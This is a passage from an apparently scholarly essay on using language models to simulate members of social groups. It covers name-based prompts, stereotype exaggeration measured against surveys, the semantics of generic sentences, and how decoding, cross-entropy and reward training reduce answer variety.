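If members seldom name their group in what they write, but their own names often appear with the text, a name in the prompt might draw on that text better than a group label. Wang and colleagues tried two names each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men, among them Ebony Washington and Jake Cook. The Black names often moved answers closer to what members wrote, though not all the way, with exceptions such as Black men on Llama 2. The White names helped less.

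The prompts with names also instructed the model to "speak exactly like" the person, and this difference in wording may have contributed. In a separate check with one identity, changing the wording made little difference except on GPT-3.5 and, to a smaller extent, Llama 2.

Names also did better than labels in the later tests by Lutz and colleagues. All the prompts were in English, yet up to 10.5% of the self-descriptions and social media bios for Hispanic personas came back in another language. The figure was below 1% for every other group. Such answers almost disappeared when a surname, rather than a label, signalled the group.

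But names don't help with the groups that need them most. No ordinary name shows that a person is blind. Lutz and colleagues could signal a non-binary persona only through the title "Mx.", and across all their prompts, non-binary personas had the least varied self-descriptions.

Names can also suggest the wrong identity. A model in the same study turned "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", meant to suggest a Black American, into a history enthusiast from Paris. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) accepted a name only if 90% of the people who had it in North Carolina's voter records shared the intended attribute, which shows how much selection the method needs.

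Names can also trigger stereotypes. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that 19 models' judgements of a text changed with names and dialect. It warns that a test of how employable "Lakisha" and "Emily" seem might find no bias, or even a correction in Lakisha's favour, while the models still make stereotyped judgements of character. Replacing a group label with a name may therefore make an answer less obviously stereotyped without making it more accurate about the person.

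### Personas from later models

The models in the Wang experiment are more than three years old, and researchers have since done related studies of newer ones. For *A Tale of Two Identities* (2026), Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues had 126 people answer six questions about themselves, such as "Please describe your average day." GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions as personas with the same demographic details. The prompts gave four levels of detail, from race alone to race, age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status, for a total of 1,512 personas.

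The researchers then looked for words that set each racial group apart from the White group, separately for the models and for the people. Some of the most distinctive were:

| Group | In the models' answers | In people's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Black | resilience, community, jazz, uplift | skills, career, tech, friends |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, land, elders, wisdom | learn, helping, business, festival |
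| Asian | parents, immigrant, expectations, kimchi | math, patient, anime, games |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, roots, heritage | technical, science, god, freedom |

The models' text was also more cheerful than the participants'. On a scale from −1 to 1, one sentiment classifier gave text from the Hispanic personas an average score of 0.81 and text from the Hispanic participants 0.48.

When the prompt gave only a race, the models' answers for White personas scored 1.68 on a measure of how varied their meanings were, against 1.11 for Asian personas and 1.10 for American Indian or Alaska Native ones. People's answers scored between 1.86 and 1.97 for all five groups. Giving the models a full profile instead of race alone lowered their score from 0.45 to 0.31 on a measure of how far each racial group's answers stood apart from the whole collection, but people's answers scored only 0.11.

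The comparison is not quite fair, because the models' instructions stated the persona's race and the participants' questions did not mention race. A Hispanic engineer describing her average day has no reason to bring up her heritage, but she might if the question began "You are a Hispanic woman". Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also did not collect imitations by outsiders, so their study shows that the models differ from members but not whom they resemble.

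In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral to write social media posts as a person with a disability, autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression. They compared these with about 1,250 Reddit posts by disabled people. At least 96% of each model's posts were positive in tone, while 53% of the real posts were negative. A classifier found signs of moderate or severe depression in 47% of the real posts but in none of GPT-4o-mini's, including those written as a person with depression. Words such as "grateful", "journey" and "inspire" were typical of the models' posts, while "pain", "doctor", "job" and "unemployed" were typical of the real ones.

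The real posts are a biased sample of how disabled people feel, because people often turn to such forums when something has gone wrong, and one of the six forums was about depression. But the gap is too large for this bias to be the only cause.

It is less clear that outsiders' text causes the cheerfulness. Non-disabled people like stories about disabled people who triumph over adversity, and disability activists have long objected to such stories. But companies also train their assistants to avoid saying anything negative about minorities, and Bombieri and colleagues suspect that this training contributes. Repeating the test on base models would help to separate these explanations.

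The same article cites an experiment in which models including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 filled in questionnaires as disabled people, and gave them lower incomes and lower life satisfaction. So a model can portray disabled people as inspiring in a post and unhappy in a questionnaire, and both portrayals are familiar from what others write about them.

The most direct evidence on models of 2026 comes from *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), in which six models replied as supportive assistants instead of impersonating anyone. The researchers took posts by people in distress, most of them suicidal, and added a sentence such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White" at the start. They then counted how often a reply presented the identity as a cause of the distress when the post had not.

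In two collections of posts, Gemini-3.8-Flash did this in 4.6% and 8.7% of its replies for marginalised identities, and in 0.5% and 0.3% for majority ones. Qwen3.5-9B's rates were very similar, while Phi-4-mini almost never did it. The rates were highest for immigrants, at 14% and 34% for Gemini. For example, one person had written about surgery, rent and a relationship. When the stated identity was "I'm White", the reply mentioned "financial worries". When it was "I'm an immigrant", the same model wrote "your immigration status" instead.

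Most replies contained no such guesses, and a prompt with guidelines from clinicians brought the average rate below 1%. The models also had a whole post about the person's troubles, which provides far more information than a persona prompt. Even so, a single added sentence sometimes displaced what the person had written, which suggests that newer models still associate certain groups with certain kinds of suffering. Goel and colleagues point out that some of these guesses may be correct, because people do not always mention every cause of their distress.

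*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, by Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, compared five open models with 193 people who rated 50 groups in a study of stereotypes. The models rated marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than the people did, and privileged groups more positively. This recent result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply repeat outsiders' opinions, since their ratings should then have matched the people's. Part of the reason for the difference may be that people are more polite in a questionnaire than in the text that models learn from. Much of that text is also older than the people's current opinions.

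### Speaking for others

Wang and colleagues argue that an outsider's imitation does a kind of harm that an ordinary mistake does not. They draw on the philosopher Linda Alcoff's work on the problem of speaking for others. When outsiders speak for a group, they can drown out its members and reinforce the hierarchy between the two. For example, parents and carers of autistic people have often campaigned for medical treatment, while autistic people's wish for accommodation and less stigma has received little attention.

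Designers have done something similar by blindfolding sighted people to find out how blind people would use a product. Someone who wears a blindfold for ten minutes mostly learns what it is like to be newly blind and unprepared. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) adds that such exercises can even lower people's opinion of what disabled people can do. Its tool for helping designers think about neurodivergent users therefore never speaks as one. The tool's language model drafts a list of assumptions about how someone might use an interface, and the designer can inspect and change them.

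A related charge is epistemic injustice, a term Wang and colleagues take from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. It occurs when people are not properly credited as sources of knowledge, including knowledge of their own lives. Stranisci and colleagues apply the term to filters that remove text about marginalised groups, and recommend consulting members of those groups about how training collections represent them. It would be an injustice of this kind to treat a model's account of what widows feel as evidence against a widow who says she feels something else.

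The White persona had the most lopsided result on the question about living with an identity, but White Americans have plenty of other ways to make themselves heard. Wang and colleagues are more concerned about non-binary people and people with impaired vision, who have fewer. They also think that the type of question matters. Being blind may influence someone's opinion on immigration, but blind people are the authority on what it is like to be blind. Replacing them with a model is therefore worse when the question is about being blind than when it is about immigration, and least worrying for a task such as labelling offensive messages.

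Wang and colleagues hold that even if a future model gave exactly the answers that members would give, researchers would still have to justify leaving the members out. Researchers also disagree about whether a perfect match would settle the scientific question. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, distinguishes those who would trust a simulation if its results matched human data from those who also want to know that it reached them by a similar process. Knowing the process matters in practice, because without that knowledge a match on the questions already checked is weak evidence that the model will match on others.

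Defenders of simulation can cite a study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar. According to the economist Steve Bickley, it shows that GPT-4 and similar models predict the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well. This is compatible with the findings of Wang and colleagues, because they deliberately chose questions on which groups differ, compared individual answers rather than averages, and let people answer in their own words. A model can correctly predict which of two messages persuades more people but still predict poorly what a blind person would say.

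Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be appropriate when it supplements human participants, for example in a pilot study that tests a questionnaire, or when recruiting people would cost too much. They also accept that it could spare people distress, since assault survivors should not have to answer a badly designed questionnaire about their assault just so that researchers can find its flaws.

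This last reason is a good one, but it is strongest for the topics on which simulated answers may be least reliable. The posts that Bombieri and colleagues collected suggest that a researcher who used GPT-4o-mini to try out a questionnaire for people with depression might conclude that such people were doing rather well. Researchers also hope to use simulation to reach small or hard-to-recruit groups, but they face the same difficulty, because these groups have usually written little of the training text and there are few human answers to check the model against.

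One compromise is to use a model's answers only together with human ones. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a method that treats the model as a possibly inadequate stand-in for group members, estimates its errors from real members' answers, and corrects for them. The method samples more people from the groups on which the model does worst. These are often marginalised groups, so their members do more of the work, and the researchers recommend telling them so and paying them accordingly.

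## How a stereotype can be partly true and still mislead

Readers rarely take a sentence such as "Women feel sad after arguments" to cover every woman or every argument, but it is hard to say what would make it true. It could mean that most women feel sad, that women feel sad more often than men do, or that sadness is part of what women are like. If 35% of women and 15% of men felt sad after arguments, the first would be false but the second true.

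### Sentences without numbers

Linguists call such a sentence a generic. It attributes a trait to a group without saying how many members have it. The simplest theory is that a generic is true if most members have the trait, but *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* (Rothermund and Deutsch, 2025) gives a pair of examples that this theory can't explain. People accept "Birds lay eggs" but reject "Birds are female", even though only healthy adult females lay eggs, so there must be more female birds than egg-laying ones.

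*When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme pair of examples. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" sounds fine even though only about 1% of them do, while "Canadians are right-handed" sounds wrong even though about 80% of them are.

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argued in 2008 that generics express the mind's default way of generalising, not statistics. This default links a trait to a category more or less strongly without attaching a number. Rothermund and Deutsch list findings that fit this account. Children start to master generics at about three, before they can use words like "most" correctly, and adults misremember sentences with such words as generics more often than the reverse. Leslie also thought that danger strengthens the link, because avoiding a harmless mosquito does much less harm than failing to avoid an infected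 one.

Other researchers think that people mainly compare groups. *Generics and Alternatives* proposes that a generic is acceptable to the degree that this difference is large:

P(trait | group) − P(trait | alternative groups)

The difference is about zero for right-handedness in Canadians, which explains why the sentence sounds wrong. But it is at most one percentage point for the West Nile virus, so this simple version must include another factor, such as danger. *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* (Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz, 2024) reports three experiments in which danger made people more willing to accept a generic, though probably by less than earlier work had suggested.

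The mosquito example can't show which theory is better, because the virus is both dangerous and more common in mosquitoes than in other animals. Hermans and colleagues therefore tested the theories together in an experiment about invented groups of aliens, so that participants could not rely on existing beliefs. Participants saw a table of how many members of two groups had some trait, then judged a generic about one of the groups. The researchers separately varied how common the trait was in that group, how common it was in the other group, and how dangerous it was. This design can show how people use frequencies they know, but someone writing about how women feel after arguments almost never has such figures.

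People may also judge generics about people differently from other generics. In *Flexible Acceptance Condition of Generics from a Probabilistic Viewpoint*, participants rejected "Teachers are female" and "Engineers are male", although about 63% of the teachers were female and 69% of the engineers were male. Perhaps such sentences sound like claims about who ought to be an engineer. So a reader can't infer what share of a group has a trait from whether a text contains a generic about it.

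A language model can read a stereotype many times without learning how often it is true. Suppose people would write "Women feel sad after arguments" about as readily if 30% of women felt sad as if 70% did. Then the sentence gives the model no reason to prefer an estimate of 70% to one of 30%, even if the model reads it a million times. But those million copies still make "sad" a very likely prediction after "Women feel".

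Readers may also take a generic to mean more than its writer had evidence for. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, describe this asymmetry in earlier experiments with invented animals. People accepted sentences like "Morseths have silver fur" when as few as 10% of the animals had the trait, but people who were given only the sentence took it to cover nearly all of them. Cella and colleagues point out that researchers knew little at the time about whether the asymmetry extends to human groups. If it does, someone who has met a few sad women can write a sentence that leads readers to expect almost every woman to be sad. Some of those readers will then write stories and advice that also become training text.

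The wording of research findings can have a similar effect. *Generics in science communication* reports that participants thought generic conclusions applied more widely than conclusions in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". So when a journalist changes "the women in this study felt sad" to "women feel sad", readers probably take the claim to apply more widely, although the participants found past-tense conclusions more credible.

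Filtering generics out of the training text would not be enough. The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues that many closely related ways of talking about social groups share the problems of generics, and that treating these substitutes as harmless would be a serious error.

### Distinctive traits and common traits

The comparison between groups has a larger role in a theory of stereotypes by four economists, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*. They start from an idea of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A trait is representative of a group if it is much more common there than in a comparison group, as measured by the ratio

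P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group)

The usual example is red hair among the Irish. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with under 2% of people worldwide. Red hair is therefore highly distinctive of the Irish, since it is at least five times as common among them as it is worldwide. But about nine in ten Irish people don't have it, so a guess that a particular Irish person has red hair would usually be wrong.

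Bordalo and colleagues make the same point about Florida, which Americans think of as a state of old people. Florida differs most from the rest of the country in its share of people over 65, but they are only about 17% of its residents. The largest age group is 19 to 44, as it is elsewhere.

In their theory, distinctive traits come to mind first, so people give them too much weight. In one version, a person multiplies each trait's true share by the ratio raised to the power θ, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If θ is 0, the beliefs are accurate. The larger θ is, the more weight shifts from the other traits to the distinctive ones.

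This can reverse the order of two emotions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's main emotions after an argument are as follows:

| Main emotion | Women | Men | Ratio, women to men | Belief about women if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 50% | 70% | 0.71 | 27% |
| Sadness | 35% | 15% | 2.33 | 62% |
| Something else | 15% | 15% | 1.00 | 11% |

Anger is the most common emotion among the women in this example, but it is even more common among the men, so it doesn't distinguish women. Sadness does, because women are more than twice as likely as men to feel sad. Someone who gives too much weight to this real difference will believe that most women feel sad, and "sad" is a worse guess about a particular woman than "angry". The real figures could look like this, but nobody knows whether they do, and we couldn't find out from a survey that reported only which sex was sadder.

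An experiment by Bordalo and colleagues shows the effect in a setting where nobody had prior beliefs. Participants looked for 15 seconds at a picture of 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple T-shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 cartoon boys. For some participants, 13 of the boys also wore purple and 12 wore green. For the others, those 12 boys wore blue instead, so only girls wore green and only boys wore blue. The girls' shirts were the same in both versions.

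Participants wrongly named the rarer colour as the more common one 35% of the time when it wasn't distinctive and 46% of the time when it was. On average, they thought there were 0.54 more purple shirts than shirts of the other colour when the rarer colour wasn't distinctive, and 0.72 fewer when it was. The true difference was one shirt. Results varied a good deal across six such experiments with more than 1,000 participants, but the pooled effect was in the same direction.

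The effect may depend on which group people learn about first. Rothermund and Deutsch introduced participants to one invented kind and then another, such as the sea creatures "Aquarids" and "Neptunians". Participants more readily accepted generics about traits unique to one kind, but only if they had met that kind second. This is plausibly because people can't notice what is distinctive about the first group until they have another to compare it with. The researchers suggest that people typically learn about minorities and outsiders second. If so, people will tend to notice how a minority differs from the majority more than the reverse.

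A language model's training text is usually shuffled, so the model doesn't learn about groups in that order. But the people who wrote the text did, and they also choose which groups to compare. Bordalo and colleagues note that the Irish seem red-haired compared with other Europeans, but that compared with the Scots, a more natural stereotype would be that the Irish are Catholic.

### The kernel of truth

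Psychologists call a stereotype that exaggerates a real difference one with a kernel of truth. For traits on a numerical scale, Bordalo and colleagues derive a simple formula for it. The believed mean of a group is

(1 + g) × the group's true mean − g × the other group's true mean

where g measures how strongly people exaggerate. A value of 0 means that they don't.

Suppose that people rate how sad they feel after an argument from 1 to 7, and that the true means are 4.8 for women and 3.2 for men. If g is 0.5, the believed means are:

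- for women, 1.5 × 4.8 − 0.5 × 3.2 = 5.6;
- for men, 1.5 × 3.2 − 0.5 × 4.8 = 2.4.

The believed gap is 3.2, twice the true gap of 1.6. In general, the formula moves each group away from the other by g times the true gap, so the believed gap is 1 + 2g times the true one.

The formula is an approximation for groups that are nearly alike. With true means of 6 and 2 and the same g, the believed mean for the first group would be 8, which is off the scale. The formula also assumes that people overestimate one group's mean by as much as they underestimate the other's, so that the believed midpoint equals the true one. If two groups have the same true mean, the formula gives the same believed mean for both, so it can't describe a stereotype with no basis in fact, such as one spread by propaganda.

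Bordalo and colleagues tested the theory on American political opinions, for which they had both people's own positions and other people's guesses about them. They used 45 moral questions from one survey and ten political questions that another survey had repeated over several decades, which made 111 comparisons. In 109 of them, people thought that liberals and conservatives were further apart than they were. They overestimated the gap by an average of 0.62 points on scales of six or seven points.

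People's guesses were also less accurate when the distinctive answer was uncommon. One survey asked how relevant it is, when judging right and wrong, whether someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person. Conservatives' most distinctive answers were far from their most common one, and people's guesses about conservatives were off by 1.06 points. For the statement that it can never be right to kill a human being, the most distinctive answer was also the most common, and the guesses were off by only 0.09 points.

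This is good evidence about political stereotypes, but we can't assume the same holds for women and sadness. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that many studies have found beliefs about race and gender to be roughly accurate, while others found exaggeration and others the opposite. Women and men probably do differ in sadness, at least in what they report, since Fischer and colleagues found that women across 37 countries reported more sadness than men. That finding doesn't show how much people exaggerate the difference, if they do at all.

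### How far models exaggerate

Jeoung and colleagues applied the formula to language models. Their main data came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. Respondents placed themselves on scales for topics such as health insurance and defence spending, and also said where they would place the Democratic and Republican parties. The researchers gave the party questions to six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, usually 20 times each.

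The table shows the mean placements on the health insurance question, where 1 stood for a government plan and 7 for private insurance. The last column gives the average gap between the parties over the nine questions that used a seven-point scale.

| Source of the answers | Republicans | Democrats | Gap | Average gap, nine questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party supporters, about themselves | 4.90 | 3.10 | 1.80 | 1.13 |
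| People's guesses about the parties | 5.13 | 2.88 | 2.25 | 1.52 |
| Llama 2 (70b) | 7.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.90 | 2.30 | 4.60 | 3.70 |

So people exaggerated the average gap by about a third, Llama 2 nearly doubled it, and GPT-3.5 more than tripled it. Llama 2 put Republicans at 7, the most extreme position, in every run of the health insurance question. (A later section discusses other evidence that post-trained models roughly double differences between groups.)

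The values of g also show that models exaggerate more than people. They average 0.44 for people and range from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini. But g is unstable when the true difference is small. Republicans and Democrats differed by only 0.27 points on women's role in society, and people's guess for Republicans was 0.91 too high, which gives a g of more than 3. Without that question, the average for people would fall to about 0.13. People also guessed too high for Democrats on that question, so part of their error was in the same direction for both parties, which the formula can't describe.

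Randomness in the models' answers was not the cause. When Jeoung and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 0 to 2, its individual answers varied more, but at every setting it placed Democrats on average about 1.4 points too low and Republicans about half a point too high.

The comparison with supporters probably overstates the exaggeration, because supporters described their own views while the models estimated the position of "the Party", which can be more extreme than the views of its average supporter. The comparison between the models and the people who guessed doesn't have this problem, because both answered the same question about the party.

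Time could affect both comparisons. The survey figures pool answers from several decades. The question on women's role, for instance, ran from 1972 to 1998, according to Bordalo and colleagues. The prompts named no year, so the models may have described the parties of recent years, which are further apart. A model that put today's Republicans at 6 on some topic could be right about them and still appear to exaggerate when compared with the pooled figure.

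The models' results were less consistent on a second set of questions, about moral values. Five of the six models exaggerated the differences, though Llama 2 did so only very slightly. The sixth, Llama 3, had a g of −0.33.

### Warning the model

People can sometimes correct a biased judgement once they know what is biasing it. Jeoung and colleagues therefore tried a prompt that explained the representativeness bias and how it relates to stereotypes, then told the model to answer with this in mind.

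To score the results, they found the answer that a model gave most disproportionately for one party. They divided the answer's rate for that party by its rate for the other, then divided the result by the share of the party's real supporters who chose it. A high score means that the model separates the parties sharply using an answer that few of that party's supporters actually gave.

On the election survey, the warning seemed to work very well for four models. GPT-4's score fell from 115 to 27, Llama 2's from 83 to 22, GPT-3.5's from 69 to 22, and Gemini's from 45 to 27. The supporters' own answers scored 18. The warning did not help the other two models much. Qwen2.5's score went from 11 to 10, and Llama 3's rose from 11 to 17. Asking the first four models to give reasons or revise their first answers also lowered their scores.

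The large falls may be misleading, because the score depends on how many times the researchers ran the model. This is because they added one to the count of every answer to avoid dividing by zero. On the question about liberal and conservative views, 37% of Republicans chose point 6. A model that put Republicans at 6 in all 20 runs, and never put Democrats there, would have a ratio of (20 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 21. Dividing by 0.37 gives a score of about 57, which is GPT-4's score without the warning. If the model gave the same answers in only five runs, the ratio would be 6 and the score about 16, which is GPT-4's score with the warning.

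GPT-4's scores on three other questions fell by the same factor of 3.5, which suggests that the researchers ran the warned version fewer times and that GPT-4 may have kept the parties just as far apart as before on these questions. The score also doesn't measure distance on the scale. A model that always answered 5 for one party and 4 for the other would have the same ratio as one that always answered 7 and 1. A more informative measure would be how far the average placements moved towards those of real supporters.

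Even a model that followed the warning would need to correct by the right amount. In the example with women's and men's sadness, halving the believed gap of 3.2 recovers the true gap of 1.6, but only because g was 0.5. If g had been 0.1, the true gap would have been about 2.7, and halving would have made the belief much less accurate. A warning that people tend to exaggerate contains no information about g for a particular group and feeling. Where survey figures exist, including them in the prompt would be more useful.

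### Accuracy to common opinion

A model that exaggerates real differences could still describe common opinion accurately, if people exaggerate them just as much. Such a model would be useful to someone studying what people believe about widowers, for example, even if those beliefs were wrong. But the party placements give some reason to doubt that models match common opinion, since the models' gaps were wider than the gaps people guessed.

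Arif Khan and colleagues tested stereotypes more directly by comparing five open models with 193 people. The models rated marginalised groups more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively. The researchers measured this mismatch using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the ratings in one set would have to move to match the other set. For example, if half of the people rate a group 3 and half rate it 4, while a model always answers 4, the distance is 0.5.

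Some distance between people and models is expected, so Arif Khan and colleagues compared it with a baseline of about 0.32, the typical distance between people's own ratings of different traits. The average distance was 1.5 to 2 times that baseline, which is a poor result if the models are to stand in for people.

The mismatch also varied between groups. The researchers calculated a ratio that compares how closely a model reproduces people's ratings for different groups, and set the lowest acceptable value at four-fifths, a threshold also used in American employment law. All five models fell below it for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status. Errors that vary between groups are harder to correct than a constant error. If a model were always half a point too negative, a researcher could add half a point. But if it is fairly accurate about what people think of one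 nationality and inaccurate about another, a comparison between the two may mostly reflect the model's errors.

Even if respondents' politeness explains part of the mismatch, the models would still be a poor substitute for a survey, because a survey records what people are willing to say.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* examined stereotypes that models apply without being asked about a group. Between January and March 2026, 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, made more than four million yes-or-no judgements about short texts. One experiment used 211 short biographies that differed only in the person's name. In the other, each text had the same content in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar.

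Names had small effects that mostly matched common stereotypes. Of the 19 models, 17 called people with Asian names intelligent more often, and 18 called them confident less often. Both differences averaged about 4 percentage points. Eighteen models called people with Black names aggressive more often, but by only 1.2 points, and the difference was statistically significant for just one model. The agreement between models is more striking than the size of the effects, although models trained on much of the same web text don't provide independent evidence.

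Dialect had much larger effects. The models judged texts in African American Vernacular English to have a professional tone 77 percentage points less often, and their writers to be educated 69 points less often. All 19 models also found anger more often in messages written in this dialect, by an average of 15 points, and the difference was significant for nine of them. The dialect versions expressed the same content, so the models were at least partly treating signs of who was speaking as signs of anger.

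These results resemble stereotypes that earlier research had found in people, but no people rated the texts in this study. The study therefore shows that the models' judgements went in the same direction as common opinion, but not whether they exaggerated it. Human readers might also have found the dialect versions less professional, and their ratings might have differed from the models' by a little or a lot.

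In experiments with fictitious job applications, American employers have called back fewer applicants with minority names. All 19 models did the reverse, favouring otherwise identical people with Black names by an average of 3 points and those with Arab names by 8. But when dialect rather than a name indicated race, all 19 rated the writer less hireable, by an average of 31 points. The study suggests that post-training overcorrected the bias that outsiders most often test for. If so, a model's agreement with common opinion on one question is a poor guide to its agreement on another, because agreement depends partly on which biases its developers looked for.

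## How many possible answers become one typical answer

In the invented group from an earlier section, 87% of the texts describe loneliness and 13% describe members who have all the company they want. A model that matched these proportions exactly, and answered 1,000 times as a member of the group, would answer "lonely" about 870 times. Real assistants often give the same answer almost every time. The less common answer can disappear during next-token training, during post-training, or when the software picks a token, and the remedy depends on where it disappears.

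### Picking the answer

With greedy decoding (a temperature of 0), the model in this example answers "lonely" all 1,000 times.

The effect of other temperatures is easy to calculate. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If "lonely" and "not lonely" are the only possible answers, this gives:

| Temperature | Share of "lonely" answers |
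|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 98% |
| 0.7 | 94% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 1.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 72% |

A high temperature restores some variety, but no temperature brings the share of "lonely" answers near 30%, the true share of lonely members in the example. Raising the temperature moves the probabilities towards an even split but never changes which answer is most probable. It also makes the tens of thousands of other tokens in a real vocabulary more probable, which is presumably why GPT-4 produced nonsense when Wang and colleagues raised its temperature to 1.4.

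Decoding is not the only cause. If it were, a temperature of 1 would restore all the variety in the training text. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told the model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and asked 200 separate times at a temperature of 1. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it always answered B. Told to answer 1 half the time and 5 half the time, it always answered 1. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, 78% of its answers were 42.

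For some of these instructions, GPT-4o's first choice was more than a million times as probable as its second. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2. So the probabilities were already extreme before the software picked anything, and the cause must lie in the model's training.

### The dispute about cross-entropy

Wang and colleagues found reduced variety in models' answers when the models answered as members of a group. They attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which they argue rewards a model for producing the more likely text and so discourages a wide range of answers.

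Cross-entropy, however, penalizes a model for dropping the less common answer. In the loneliness example from an earlier section, the average penalty is lowest, at 0.39, when the model gives "lonely" a probability of 87%. At 99%, the average would rise to 0.61 because each text about a contented member would add a much larger penalty. At 100%, the average would be infinite.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues can't settle the matter because all four models had gone through post-training. They also limited their claim to models trained in the usual way, to maximise the likelihood of online text, and made no claim about training on human feedback.

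*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) gives the most detailed reply. It measures variety by the collision probability, which is the probability that two independent answers to the same question are identical. For the loneliness text, this is 0.87² + 0.13², or about 0.77. The ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by that of the data. When R is 1, the model's answers repeat as often as the data's. They are too uniform when R is above 1 and too varied when it is below 1.

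A model trained on a limited sample can err in either direction. Suppose the true split between two answers is 50/50, and one training sample produces a model with a 60/40 split while another produces one with 40/60. The two models are right on average, but for each, the chance that two answers match (the collision probability) is 0.52 instead of 0.50. Random error of this kind always makes answers more alike on average. But if a model starts out too even, for instance with 70/30 where the data has 87/13, its answers are too varied, and this can outweigh the effect of random error.

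They also prove that the collision probabilities of model and data can differ by at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the part of the cross-entropy that training can reduce. If training brings the divergence down to 0.01, for example, the difference is at most 0.1. As the model approaches the lowest possible cross-entropy, the difference approaches zero.

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four small assistants on people's answers to three large surveys, including the General Social Survey in the United States. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had a typical R between 1.6 and 2.9 (at 2.9, a model has about a third as many effective answers as people do). With enough survey data, R came close to 1 for all four models on all three surveys. On programming problems, the models' R values started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both directions.

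One weakness of R is that it ignores which answer is more common, so a model that answered "lonely" 13% of the time would have a perfect R of 1 in the loneliness example. The survey experiment suggests that training on survey answers could correct more than a lack of variety. If the survey includes people who would never have written about their loneliness, a model trained on its answers gets the lowest penalty by answering "lonely" 30% of the time, as in the survey, instead of 87%, as in the text. Such a model would still depend on how honestly people answer and on someone having asked that group that question.

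However, more training data can reduce variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on stories beginning "Once upon a time". Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger post-trained models wrote less varied ones. In the paper's fine-tuning runs, variety fell as the number of examples grew.

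This result is consistent with what Skobelev and colleagues found, though it looks like the opposite. In both cases, training made the models resemble their data more closely. The survey answers came from many people who disagreed, while the example answers used to train assistants cover a much narrower range. If a question about a woman's feelings comes with only one example answer, "sadness", cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "sadness" a probability of 100%. Wang and colleagues are therefore right that training with this loss can flatten a group, but only if the training examples already leave out the variation within it.

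Springer and colleagues propose a remedy that protects the variety of the original text. They add short labels for topic, people and events to the documents used in next-token training, so the model learns to write a label before the text. In post-training, they update only how the model writes the answer for a given label, not how it chooses labels. In their story test, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in variety between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. Only a developer can use this method because it changes training from the start.

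### How a reward changes the probabilities

After learning from examples, an assistant usually learns from ratings. In the standard form of this training, a reward model learns to predict people's ratings and gives each answer y a score r(y). The developer then looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × (Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model from the base model)

The number β sets how heavily training penalises a departure from the base model. This problem has an exact solution:

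trained(y) = base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 100%. Each answer keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. (In practice the starting model has usually learned from examples already, and training only approximates the solution.)

A small difference in reward can make one answer much more common than another. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer "sad" and 45% prefer "angry". In the usual model of preferences, the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. If the base model gave both answers the same probability and β is 0.1, the odds of "sad" become exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4 to 1, so the trained model answers "sad" 88% of the time. If β is 0.05, it answers "sad" 98% of the time, even though 45% of raters preferred "angry".

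Raters may also favour whatever reads as familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias, and point to psychological research in which people like things more after seeing them often and find easily processed text more believable. They write the reward as

r(y) = quality(y) + α × ln base(y)

The base model's probability serves as the measure of familiarity, and α is the weight that raters give it. Putting this reward into the solution gives

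trained(y) ∝ base(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

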